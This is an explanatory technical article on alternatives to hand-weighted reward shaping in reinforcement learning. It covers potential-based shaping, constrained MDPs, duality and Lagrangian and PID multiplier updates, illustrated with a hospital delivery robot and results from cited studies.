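# Constrained and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning as alternatives to reward shaping

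## What is reward shaping, and why look for an alternative?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. The system's designer has to write the rule that produces the reward. Reward shaping means adding terms to that rule, either to speed up learning or to steer the agent's behaviour. Constrained and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning are two families of methods that steer behaviour with less reliance on hand-weighted terms.

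Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a hospital where some floor tiles are wet. At any moment the robot is in a state (its position, say) and picks an action (move one tile, or wait). Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, nowadays usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action. The designer gives the robot 10 points for a delivery and subtracts 0.5 for every move, because moves drain the battery. An episode is one attempt, from the loading bay until the delivery or a time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many systems discount rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps into the episode by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

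In a training run, the robot attempts the delivery repeatedly while an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with high returns more likely. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, but training may not reach one. Each run also starts from a random point, called the seed, so two runs with the same reward can end in different behaviour.

### Shaping that leaves the optimal policy alone

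The delivery bonus is hard to learn from because a robot that moves at random may take a long time to reach the goal, and until then the reward doesn't indicate which moves were good. An obvious remedy is to add a small reward for progress, but this can teach the wrong behavior. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

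Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, and adds to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s' the amount

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted extras add up to

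[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same constant, and any policy that was optimal before is still optimal.

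Suppose the robot starts eight moves from the goal, Φ is minus the number of moves to the goal by the shortest route, and there is no discounting. Going straight there earns eight bonuses of 1. A detour with eleven moves toward the goal and three away from it also earns 8 in total. With discounting, some moves around a loop can give a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but the discounted sum reduces to the same boundary term, so looping cannot raise the return. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that, when episodes never end and all behaviours share the same distribution of starting states, potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking of behaviours, not just the best policy.

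The condition about endings is easy to overlook. Each step's extra subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that after the last step there is no next one to do this. Suppose the robot waits in the loading bay until time runs out. If the potential there stays at −8, its extras sum to 0, while those of every robot that delivers sum to 8, so the designer has unintentionally added a bonus for delivery.

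Setting the final potential to zero corrects the sum, but it can produce strange rewards on individual steps. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) considers a navigation task in which an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or dies. If the potential is never positive, the shaping reward on the last step is −Φ(s), which is zero or more even if that step is fatal. For example, if Φ is minus the number of moves to the goal, a delivery robot that drives into a stairwell eight moves from the goal receives a bonus of 8 points. The optimal policy is unchanged, but this bonus could mislead a robot early in training, before it has found that policy.

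The theorem's converse is that, among bonuses that depend only on the move, only the potential-based form preserves the optimal policy in every environment (apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it).

### Penalties that are meant to change the behaviour

Often the designer wants to change which policy is optimal. The robot's reward so far doesn't account for wet floor, and the shortest route crosses four wet tiles. So the designer subtracts a penalty w for each wet tile, with w chosen before training. This fixed penalty is also called reward shaping, although potential-based shaping is meant to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Constraints and risk measures are possible replacements for the fixed penalty, and a designer can combine them with potential-based shaping.

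(Usage varies. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reserve the word "shaping" for hints about how to behave, as opposed to measures of the outcomes that matter. On that definition the wet-floor penalty is shaping if wet tiles merely stand in for falls, and part of the true reward if wheel tracks on a wet floor are themselves the harm.)

Suppose the robot can take the short route, take a detour that is dry except for one wet tile in a doorway, or stay where it is. The undiscounted returns are as follows.

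| Behaviour | Moves | Wet tiles | Return | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 8 | 4 | 6 − 4w | 4 | −2 | −14 |
| Detour | 14 | 1 | 3 − w | 2.5 | 1 | −2 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal policy drives straight through the water when w is below 1 and never leaves the loading bay when w is above 3. It takes the detour the designer wanted only for weights between 1 and 3. That range depends on facts unrelated to how bad wet floor is. If a locked door lengthens the detour by two moves, the range shrinks to weights between about 1.33 and 2. Weights of 1.2 and 2.5 both used to produce the detour, but now 1.2 sends the robot through the water and 2.5 keeps it in the loading bay.

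In a real task, unlike in the table, nobody knows the routes or their returns beforehand, so the designer has to search for good weights. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. An engineer decides what the behaviour should be, writes a reward for which that behaviour is optimal, trains an agent, checks what it does, then changes the reward and trains again. The paper reports the same two failures as in the table, with low weights that the agent ignores and high weights that distract it from its task. In the paper's own searches, good weights became scarcer with each added requirement. Because current algorithms do not reliably find the optimal policy, bad behaviour may also come from a failed training run with a good reward, and the engineer cannot tell by watching the agent whether the reward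 or the training is at fault.

Standing still can earn a higher return than moving during training, even when the weight is right for the fully trained robot. A beginner that crosses six wet tiles on the detour gets a return of −9 at w = 2, so waiting looks better, and a robot that waits gets no practice. Knox and colleagues describe the same problem in cars, where a heavy collision penalty can correctly teach the algorithm that its current policy is not fit to drive, but leave it stuck not moving. They add that a collision weight that works at one level of skill would generally have to rise as the driving improves, and suggest starting it low and raising it to its true value, which is not possible with a single weight fixed in advance.

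### What happens when people tune rewards

Trial and error is nearly universal in this work. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, eight of which describe how the reward was designed. All eight rewards began as a weighted sum, whose weights or terms were then revised by hand until the trained car was satisfactory. The reviewers found shaping terms in 13 of the 19 publications, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or for not changing lanes, although changing lanes is sometimes the safe thing to do.

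They also tested nine of the reward functions by comparing the return of a drive that crashes halfway with the return of leaving the car parked. The crash had the higher return under seven of the nine. Even the most cautious of the nine gives driving a higher return than staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, by the team's rough estimate. This standard is unfair to one of the nine, which belongs to a racing video game. The other eight show that a reward function can be far from anything its designer would defend and still produce a car that looks acceptable in testing.

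*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examined how people arrive at their rewards, which a review of published rewards cannot show. In a preliminary survey of 24 practitioners, 92% reported designing their latest reward by trial and error. In the main study, 30 people had one hour to design a reward for a toy problem. An agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another, should spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward had just four numbers to set, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

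Just over half the participants (53%) submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were right, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. As in the locked door example, a longer trip changes what the weights add up to. The researchers attributed much of the problem to participants scoring how good each situation is in itself and forgetting that the agent adds up the scores. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the optimal policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

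Almost everyone (97%) added hints that the task did not need, since all the available algorithms could learn from the plain measure of success. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting a reward to the algorithm. This comparison is a little harsh, because the task was to submit a good combination of reward, algorithm and settings, and the researchers tested the reward without the algorithm and settings submitted with it.

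Their computer experiments are stronger evidence. They ranked 5,196 reward functions for the same problem by how well agents performed with them, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order), so carefully tuned reward weights may have to be tuned again when the algorithm changes. All these results come from one small grid world, and seven of the 30 "experts" were advanced undergraduates, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the kinds of mistake observed.

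Later studies tested whether people can at least recognise a good reward. Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the same grid world, along with a domain expert's ranking of sample behaviours. From the reward functions alone, participants picked the better one 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than guessing. When they saw a score for how well each reward function's ranking agreed with the expert's, the average rose to 93%.

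In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then had another 11 practitioners set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, from scratch. Those without the score changed the weights 50 times on average, and those with it 44 times. Agents landed on the pad in 20% of attempts when trained on rewards designed without the score, and in 63% when trained on rewards designed with it. The group without the score had only five people, and the standard error of its success rate is as large as the mean. With five rates between 0 and 1, this is possible only if one person's reward nearly always worked and the other four's almost never did. Each change to the weights was quick to evaluate, because participants saw at once how it affected the returns of recorded landings and did not have to train an agent.

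Language models can now write reward functions. In Eureka, for example, a model writes several candidate rewards as program code, an agent trains on each, and the model revises the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such methods and notes that rewards written this way typically far surpass those that people write. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight candidates produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Further rounds bring smaller and smaller gains, probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums and the revisions mainly adjust the coefficients, which is the same work an engineer does, only faster.

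A policy can also score well on a shaped reward and still behave badly. Two of the researchers watched recordings of trained policies for a humanoid robot's walking and crawling tasks, and judged all nine that scored above 75% to be unnatural. This is weak evidence, since the judgment is subjective and both raters were on the research team. Another result doesn't depend on taste. A simulated care robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A designer could have set a force limit directly in newtons, without first working out how many reward points a newton is worth.

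These studies measure how hard reward engineering is, but not how much easier the alternatives are, because none of them let participants set a limit instead of a weight. A constraint is an upper limit on the expected value of some cost, such as one wet tile per delivery, and the policy is trained to maximise reward within that limit. A risk measure is a function that reduces the distribution of returns to a single number to maximise, and it can make the worst deliveries count for more than they would in an average.

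## What can a constraint express that a weighted reward cannot?

The formal setting for a constraint is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The classic account of it is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). In a CMDP each move produces a reward r and, separately, one or more costs c₁, …, cₙ. The designer gives each cost a limit dᵢ. For a policy π, let J(π) be the expected return, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], and let Cᵢ(π) be the same expected sum with the cost cᵢ in place of the reward. The problem is to

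maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

A policy is feasible if it meets every limit. Policies may randomise. The limits apply to averages over episodes, so under a limit of one wet tile per episode, the delivery robot may cross four wet tiles in one episode if it crosses none in the next three.

Under a limit of one wet tile, the robot's best feasible policy is the detour, which any penalty between 1 and 3 also produces. A weight can therefore replace the limit in this example. But some limits have no weight that leads to the same policy, so a constraint is more than a convenient way to choose a weight.

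### A tie that no weight can break

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a counterexample with two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right. In the right state it can only stay. Under the reward function r₀, moving right earns 1, and so does each step in the right state. A second reward function, r₁, is the same except that moving right earns −1. The agent should maximise the expected value of r₀ while keeping the expected value of r₁ at zero or above, which is a cost limit with the sign reversed. The discount factor is zero to keep the arithmetic short, so only the first step counts.

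A policy here is a single number p, the probability of staying when the agent is in the left state. Szepesvári leaves open how often the agent starts there, so suppose it does so 80% of the time. The expected values are then

r₀: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2 = 1 − 0.8p
r₁: −0.8(1 − p) + 0.2 = 0.8p − 0.6.

The value of r₁ is at least zero when p is at least 0.75, and the value of r₀ falls as p rises. The best feasible policy therefore stays with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4. If the agent cannot randomise, its only feasible policy is to always stay, which earns 0.2.

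Now suppose the designer trains the agent on the weighted reward r₀ + λr₁ instead.

| Policy in the left state | r₀ | r₁ | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave | 1 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Stay with probability 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The optimal policy always leaves if λ is below 1, which breaks the limit, and always stays if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, every policy scores 0.4, including those that break the limit, so maximizing the weighted reward doesn't favor 0.75 over any other choice.

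The best policy also depends on how often the agent starts in each state, whereas in an ordinary problem a single policy is best for every distribution of starting states. If the agent starts on the left only 60% of the time, the best probability of staying drops from 0.75 to 1/3, because episodes that start on the right build up a surplus of r₁ that can offset a shortfall in those that start on the left. A designer who wants a limit to hold from every starting state, not just on average, has to impose it for each one.

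The tie comes from the problem's geometry. A policy's occupancy measure gives, for each state and action, the discounted share of time the agent spends taking that action in that state. The return and the costs are linear in these shares, and so are the conditions the shares must satisfy (the time spent in a state has to match the flow into it). A CMDP is therefore a linear program, which maximises a linear function over a region with flat sides. The corners of the region correspond to deterministic policies, which never randomise. A weighted reward is also linear on this region, so it always has a maximum at a corner. A cost limit removes part of the region, and the best remaining point may lie partway along an edge of the original region. Points in the middle of that edge maximise the weighted reward only at the weight for which every policy on the edge ties.

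With n constraints, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, a result Szepesvári credits to Altman's book.

### When the right answer is not even tied for best

Some designers will not accept a policy that chooses actions at random. Szepesvári mentions websites and self-driving cars, where somebody may have to explain why the system treated two people differently. But ruling out randomisation makes the problem much harder. Eugene Feinberg showed in 2000 that even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case.

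A weighted reward can also fail to make the best feasible behaviour optimal at any weight. Suppose the robot's detour took 18 moves instead of 14, so that its return before any penalty was 1 instead of 3. Under a limit of one wet tile, it would still be the best feasible choice among the three behaviours. With a weighted reward, it would beat standing still only if the penalty were below 1, and the short route only if the penalty were above 1.67. No penalty meets both conditions, so the detour is never optimal, even in a tie.

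Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* against fixed penalties for firm requirements in deep learning, and they show the same failure with a simple calculus example. The problem is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2. The cosine falls as x grows, so the answer is the largest x allowed, π/6, where the cosine is about 0.87. A fixed penalty changes the problem to minimising cos x + c·sin x, whose graph is an arch, so the lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is twice the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, where the cosine is largest. If c is set to the Lagrange multiplier, the weight that theory would recommend (about 0.58), π/6 is the top of the arch and therefore the worst choice in the interval.

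The trade-off has a different shape from the one in the two-state world. There, a policy that sometimes stays has values of r₀ and r₁ on the straight line between those of always staying and always leaving, so at the right weight it ties with both. Here the problem is non-convex, meaning that the points between 0 and π/2 lie on a curve that dips below the straight line joining the extremes, so a compromise scores worse than at least one extreme at every weight.

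If the limit applies to averages, randomising removes the bulge. Choosing x = 0 or x = π/2 by coin flip gives an average sine of 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.5, which is better than 0.87. The robot with the 18-move detour could drive through the water in one episode out of four and stay in the loading bay in the other three. It would average one wet tile and a return of 1.5, compared with a return of 1 for the detour. No hospital would want this, but it is the correct solution to the problem as stated, because the limit covers only the average number of wet tiles and nothing requires the robot to deliver every time.

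### The multiplier gives the value but not the policy

A defender of weighted rewards can appeal to the theory of duality. For a problem with one cost and a multiplier λ of zero or more, define

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

For a given λ this is the expected return under a weighted reward, plus a constant, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can try to maximise it. Its maximum over all policies, U(λ), is an upper bound on the return of any feasible policy, because a feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d and its multiplier term is therefore never negative. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds over all λ and the return of the best feasible policy.

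*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The proof relies on randomised policies. Take two limits and the best policy for each. The average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose return and cost are the averages of the original two. This policy meets the limit midway between the two, so the best return under that limit is at least the average of the two best returns. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, and a standard theorem then gives a gap of zero.

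In the two-state world, for example, U(λ) is 1 − 0.6λ for λ up to 1 and 0.2 + 0.2λ beyond that. Its minimum is 0.4, at λ = 1, which equals what the best feasible policy earns. The same calculation for the cosine problem gives 0.5, which the coin flip achieves, but no single x does better than 0.87, so the gap is about 0.37.

Neural network policies can run into either failure, depending on what the network can represent. Paternain and colleagues also proved that if the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within an error ε in every state, the value found through the multipliers falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to ε/(1 − γ). With a rich enough network, the bulge therefore almost disappears, but ties remain. They illustrated this on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal over one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability.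 When they forced the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, the shortfall grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn the task.

They concede that most networks in use are not rich in this sense. Many output only the mean of a bell curve, sometimes with its spread, from which the agent draws its action. Such a policy cannot mix two very different actions without also trying everything in between, so the bulge can return. The gap can also be non-zero when the limit has to hold under a whole range of possible transition probabilities, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a counterexample. (Training can also get stuck in a poor policy because the return is not concave in the network's parameters, but that happens without constraints too.)

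A duality gap of zero guarantees that the best multiplier gives the value of the optimal policy, but not that maximising the weighted reward gives the policy itself, which is what the designer wants. The 2019 paper concluded that the constrained and weighted problems are essentially equivalent. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, qualified this conclusion. It proved that every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the weighted reward at the best multiplier, but many policies that are not optimal for the constrained problem can maximise it too.

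A monitoring task has constraints that a weighted reward cannot enforce. An agent moves between a central location and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much as possible in the centre. At each step it can move from the centre to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the centre. Flipping a fair coin at every step to choose its move solves the task exactly. Suppose instead that the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in the centre and λ₁ or λ₂ for each step in the corresponding region. If both weights are below 1, it returns to the centre at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If either is above 1, it stays permanently in the region with the larger weight. If both equal 1, all policies tie, so even the best weights don't favour a policy that meets the constraints.

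### Getting a policy back

One remedy is to average the policies the agent learns during training, by storing them and drawing one at random for each episode. These policies differ because the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ as training proceeds. In the two-state world, the agent learns "always leave" while λ is below 1 and "always stay" while λ is above 1. Drawing "always stay" three times out of four gives an expected r₀ of 0.4 and an expected r₁ of 0, as required. But Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that with neural networks this means storing the whole sequence of networks, because averaging their parameters does not average their policies.

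They propose making the multiplier λ part of the state. During training, the network receives λ as an extra input and learns to maximise the weighted reward for many values of λ, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. After training, λ continues to change, rising while the agent is behind on a requirement and falling while it is ahead. It therefore tracks how much more time the agent needs to spend in each region. In the monitoring task, the agent alternated between always staying in a region and always leaving it. Neither policy meets the requirements on its own, but over 1,000 rounds of ten steps, the average share of time in the region was a third.

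If some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, and some technical assumptions hold, the method guarantees that the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1 and that its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum. Here η is the multiplier step size and B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss its target.

The team also ran a larger version with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The test was undemanding because the requirements took up only half of the available time and there was no other reward to maximise. It therefore gives little evidence of how much reward the method gives up to meet its limits. The guarantee covers only the long run, so it would not stop a patrol robot from neglecting one region for a while.

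### When a fixed weight is enough

If only one policy is optimal at the best multiplier, that policy solves the constrained problem, and training with this multiplier as a fixed weight is enough. This is true for the delivery robot with the 14-move detour and a limit of one wet tile, where the detour is the only optimal policy at any weight between 1 and 3. If the hospital allowed two wet tiles per episode, the best policy would take the short route in one episode out of three and the detour in the others, for an average return of 4. This policy is optimal only at a weight of 1, where the two routes tie.

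Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties between policies to be common. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, while constrained problems often need a random one, and both can be true only if several policies tie. The practical effect is less clear. With one limit, the optimal policy has to randomise in at most one state, so a good fixed weight can produce a deterministic policy that differs from the optimum only there. In a task with thousands of states the difference may be negligible, unless that state is a fork like the loading bay, where one choice determines the whole route. The examples proving that a fixed weight can fail have two or three states, and neither Szepesvári nor Calvo-Fullana and colleagues measured how much return a fixed weight loses in a large task.

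The designer also has to find the right weight. Ramirez and colleagues grant that a fixed penalty is sound in convex problems, but only if the right weight is known. In a CMDP, that weight depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer normally doesn't know. When the locked door lengthened the detour, the range of good weights shrank, but the limit of one wet tile was still correct.

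### The reward hypothesis

These examples bear on the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for anyone whose problem includes constraints of this kind.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that rewards that depend only on the current move have limits even for agents that never randomise. Such a reward cannot express every set of acceptable policies, every ranking of policies or every ranking of trajectories. One of their examples has two states with two actions each, and every policy is acceptable except the one that picks the second action in both states. If a reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and optimal,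 the second action must be as good as the first in each state, so the forbidden policy is optimal too. A reward can still rank the forbidden policy last if the acceptable ones need not be equally good. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which preferences between lotteries over histories a reward can express, where a history is everything that happens in an episode. Four of their five conditions are the axioms of expected utility theory. The person can compare any two lotteries, the comparisons never run in a circle, a small enough change in the odds never causes a jump in preference, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, never reverses which is preferred (independence). Together these four guarantee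 a reward, but it may depend on the whole history. The fifth condition, about how preferences change when the same move comes before two histories, ensures that the reward depends only on the latest move. The reward hypothesis holds for exactly those preferences that satisfy all five conditions.

A limit on an average cost violates independence. Suppose the hospital wants the highest return while allowing an average of at most one wet tile per episode. It prefers the 14-move detour to the short route, which crosses four wet tiles. If the robot instead sets out in only one episode out of four, chosen at random, and stands still in the rest, both routes meet the limit. The hospital now prefers the short route, which has the higher average return, 1.5 against 0.75. Its preference has reversed, even though each route was mixed with standing still at the same odds.

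The reason for the limit determines whether this reversal counts against the constraint or against the axiom. If every wet tile carries the same small chance of a fall, the harm grows in proportion to the number of tiles, and the reversal makes no sense. The hospital should work out how much harm a fall does and use a weight. If the limit exists because the cleaners can mop up an average of one wet tile per episode, the reversal is reasonable, and no fixed penalty per tile describes what the hospital wants.

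## How does a Lagrangian method set the penalty weight during training?

A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight, a multiplier λ, during training. The weight usually starts at zero. After each batch of episodes, the method compares the measured cost with the limit, raising λ if the cost is above the limit and lowering it if the cost is below. The designer chooses the limit and the size of these adjustments, but not the weight.

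The rule follows from another way of writing the constrained problem:

maximise over π the lowest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

If a policy breaks the limit, C(π) − d is positive, and a large λ makes the expression as low as one likes. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest value is J(π), at λ = 0. The maximum is therefore at the best feasible policy. Algorithms reverse the order, which leaves the value unchanged because the duality gap is zero. They improve the policy for the current λ, then move λ in the direction that lowers the expression. Its slope in λ is d − C(π), so a step downhill is

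λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where J_C is the measured cost and η is the multiplier step size. The maximum with zero keeps the agent from ever earning a bonus for cost.

### One training cycle

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. A Lagrangian version repeats the following cycle.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of moves and record the reward and cost of each.
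2. Average the total reward and total cost of the episodes that ended in the batch. These averages estimate the return and J_C.
3. Update two critics, which are networks that predict from a state how much reward and how much cost are still to come.
4. Work out two advantages for each move. The reward advantage A_R is the amount by which the reward after the move exceeded the critic's prediction, and the cost advantage A_C is the same for cost. Combine them into A = (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
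5. Make moves with a positive A more likely and moves with a negative A less likely. PPO goes over the batch several times, but gives no credit for changing a move's probability by more than a set fraction.
6. Update λ and start again.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) used batches of 13,312 moves, with eight passes over each batch and a 10% cap on the change in probability. They updated λ before the policy so that each policy update reflected the newest cost measurement.

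Suppose driving over a wet tile has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. At λ = 1.225, A is about 0.35, and the robot learns to drive over the tile more often. At λ = 2.975, A is about −0.25, and the robot learns to avoid it. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large multiplier from causing an equally large change in the policy.

With two critics, neither needs retraining just because λ has changed. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) instead subtracts λ times the cost from every reward and trains a single critic on the result. This is simpler, but the critic's predictions go out of date whenever λ changes.

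### Why the multiplier is meant to be slow

The update is a true downhill step only if J_C is the cost of the policy that is best for the current λ. During training, the policy is usually still adapting to the last change in λ, so J_C is the cost of a partly adapted policy.

Vivek Borkar's 2005 analysis of a learning algorithm for CMDPs and the convergence proof for RCPO address this by separating the timescales of the updates. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest, with the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's shrinking toward zero. The penalty weight therefore stays nearly constant while the policy adapts, and the multiplier's updates are based on a policy that has nearly finished adapting.

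Stooke and colleagues point out that when the multiplier changes slowly, the policy may break the limit for many iterations before the penalty takes full effect. A faster multiplier makes the limit affect the policy sooner, but the assumption behind the proofs no longer holds.

### Where the oscillation comes from

Suppose the limit is 25, λ starts at 0, η is 0.035, and the first three measured costs are 60, 40 and 10. λ rises by 0.035 × 35 to 1.225, then by 0.035 × 15 to 1.75, then falls by 0.035 × 15 to 1.225. The cost is now 15 below the limit, yet the penalty weight is the same as after the first measurement, when the cost was 35 above the limit. Even if the cost stays at 10, λ needs three more updates to return to zero.

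A weight of 1.225 might have been enough to bring the cost down to 25 eventually, but the cost had only fallen to 40 by the second measurement, so the rule raised the weight further. In general, λ rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The heavy penalty then drives the cost too low, and the agent gives up reward unnecessarily. λ falls while the cost is below the limit and is lowest when the cost comes back up to it, so the cost overshoots again. In plots of such runs, the multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

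Platt and Barr worked out the mathematics in 1988, and Stooke and colleagues build on their result. Take a problem with one parameter x, where the aim is to minimise f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. If x and λ both change continuously along their gradients, the two update rules combine into

x″ + A x′ + α g(x) g′(x) = 0, where A = f″(x) + λg″(x)

and α is the step size of the multiplier. A weight on a spring obeys an equation of the same form. The last term pulls x back toward the constraint and A acts as friction. With a large positive A the swings die out quickly, and with a small one they go on for a long time.

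If A is negative, the swings grow. This happens in the cosine problem from the discussion of fixed penalties, where f is cos x, g is sin x − 0.5 and the answer is π/6. A is about −1.15 there, so the updates spiral away from the answer even if they start very close to it.

### Proportional and derivative terms

In control engineering, a controller that responds to the running total of past errors is an integral controller, and the multiplier update is exactly that. Engineers usually add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and often a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. The three together make a PID controller. The version that Stooke and colleagues designed for the multiplier first computes

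Δ = J_C − d and I ← max(0, I + Δ),

and then sets

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_C,previous)).

The integral term K_I I is the old update, with K_I replacing η. The proportional term K_P Δ adds to the penalty while the cost is above the limit and subtracts from it as soon as the cost falls below the limit. In the example, setting K_P to 0.05 gives the following multipliers.

| Measured cost | Δ | Integral term | Proportional term | λ |
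|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 1.225 | 1.75 | 2.975 |
| 40 | 15 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 10 | −15 | 1.225 | −0.75 | 0.475 |

The penalty is now heaviest when the violation is largest, and it has mostly gone by the third measurement. (The table keeps the costs fixed for comparison. In a real run the heavier early penalty would change them.)

The derivative term is zero while the cost falls, so it never slows an improvement. Suppose the next measured cost is 20, below the limit but rising. Without a derivative term, λ would be 0.8. With K_D = 0.05, it is 1.3, so the penalty increases before the cost reaches the limit. Batch-to-batch noise can look like a trend, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed this term and compared each cost with the one from 15 iterations earlier.

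A proportional term of strength β adds a nonnegative amount, β(g′)², to the friction in the spring equation. In the cosine problem, any β above about 1.54 makes the total friction positive at the solution, so updates that start near the solution converge to it.

The integral term is still necessary. Suppose holding the cost at its limit of 25 takes a weight of 1. A proportional term alone gives a weight of zero at that cost, so the cost rises again. With a gain of 0.05, the cost settles somewhere between 25 and 45, at a weight below 1, and stays above the limit.

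Stooke and colleagues tested their controllers in Safety Gym, a set of simulated OpenAI tasks where robots move around an arena and incur a cost for touching hazards. The plain update led to oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most environments. They made a closer comparison on four tasks, with cost limits of 25 for a point-like robot, 50 for a car, and 50 and 200 for a four-legged robot with 12 joints. For each setting, they totaled the amounts by which the cost exceeded its limit during training and averaged the totals over four runs. Proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 lowered this total on all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. On the four-legged robot's harder task, these gains also reached combinations of high return and low total violation that no setting of the plain update reached.

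Surprisingly, speeding up the plain update by raising K_I made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but it also lowered returns. With K_I = 0.1, the penalty jumped between almost zero and almost its maximum from one iteration to the next, so the agent had little chance to learn from its reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the penalty stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

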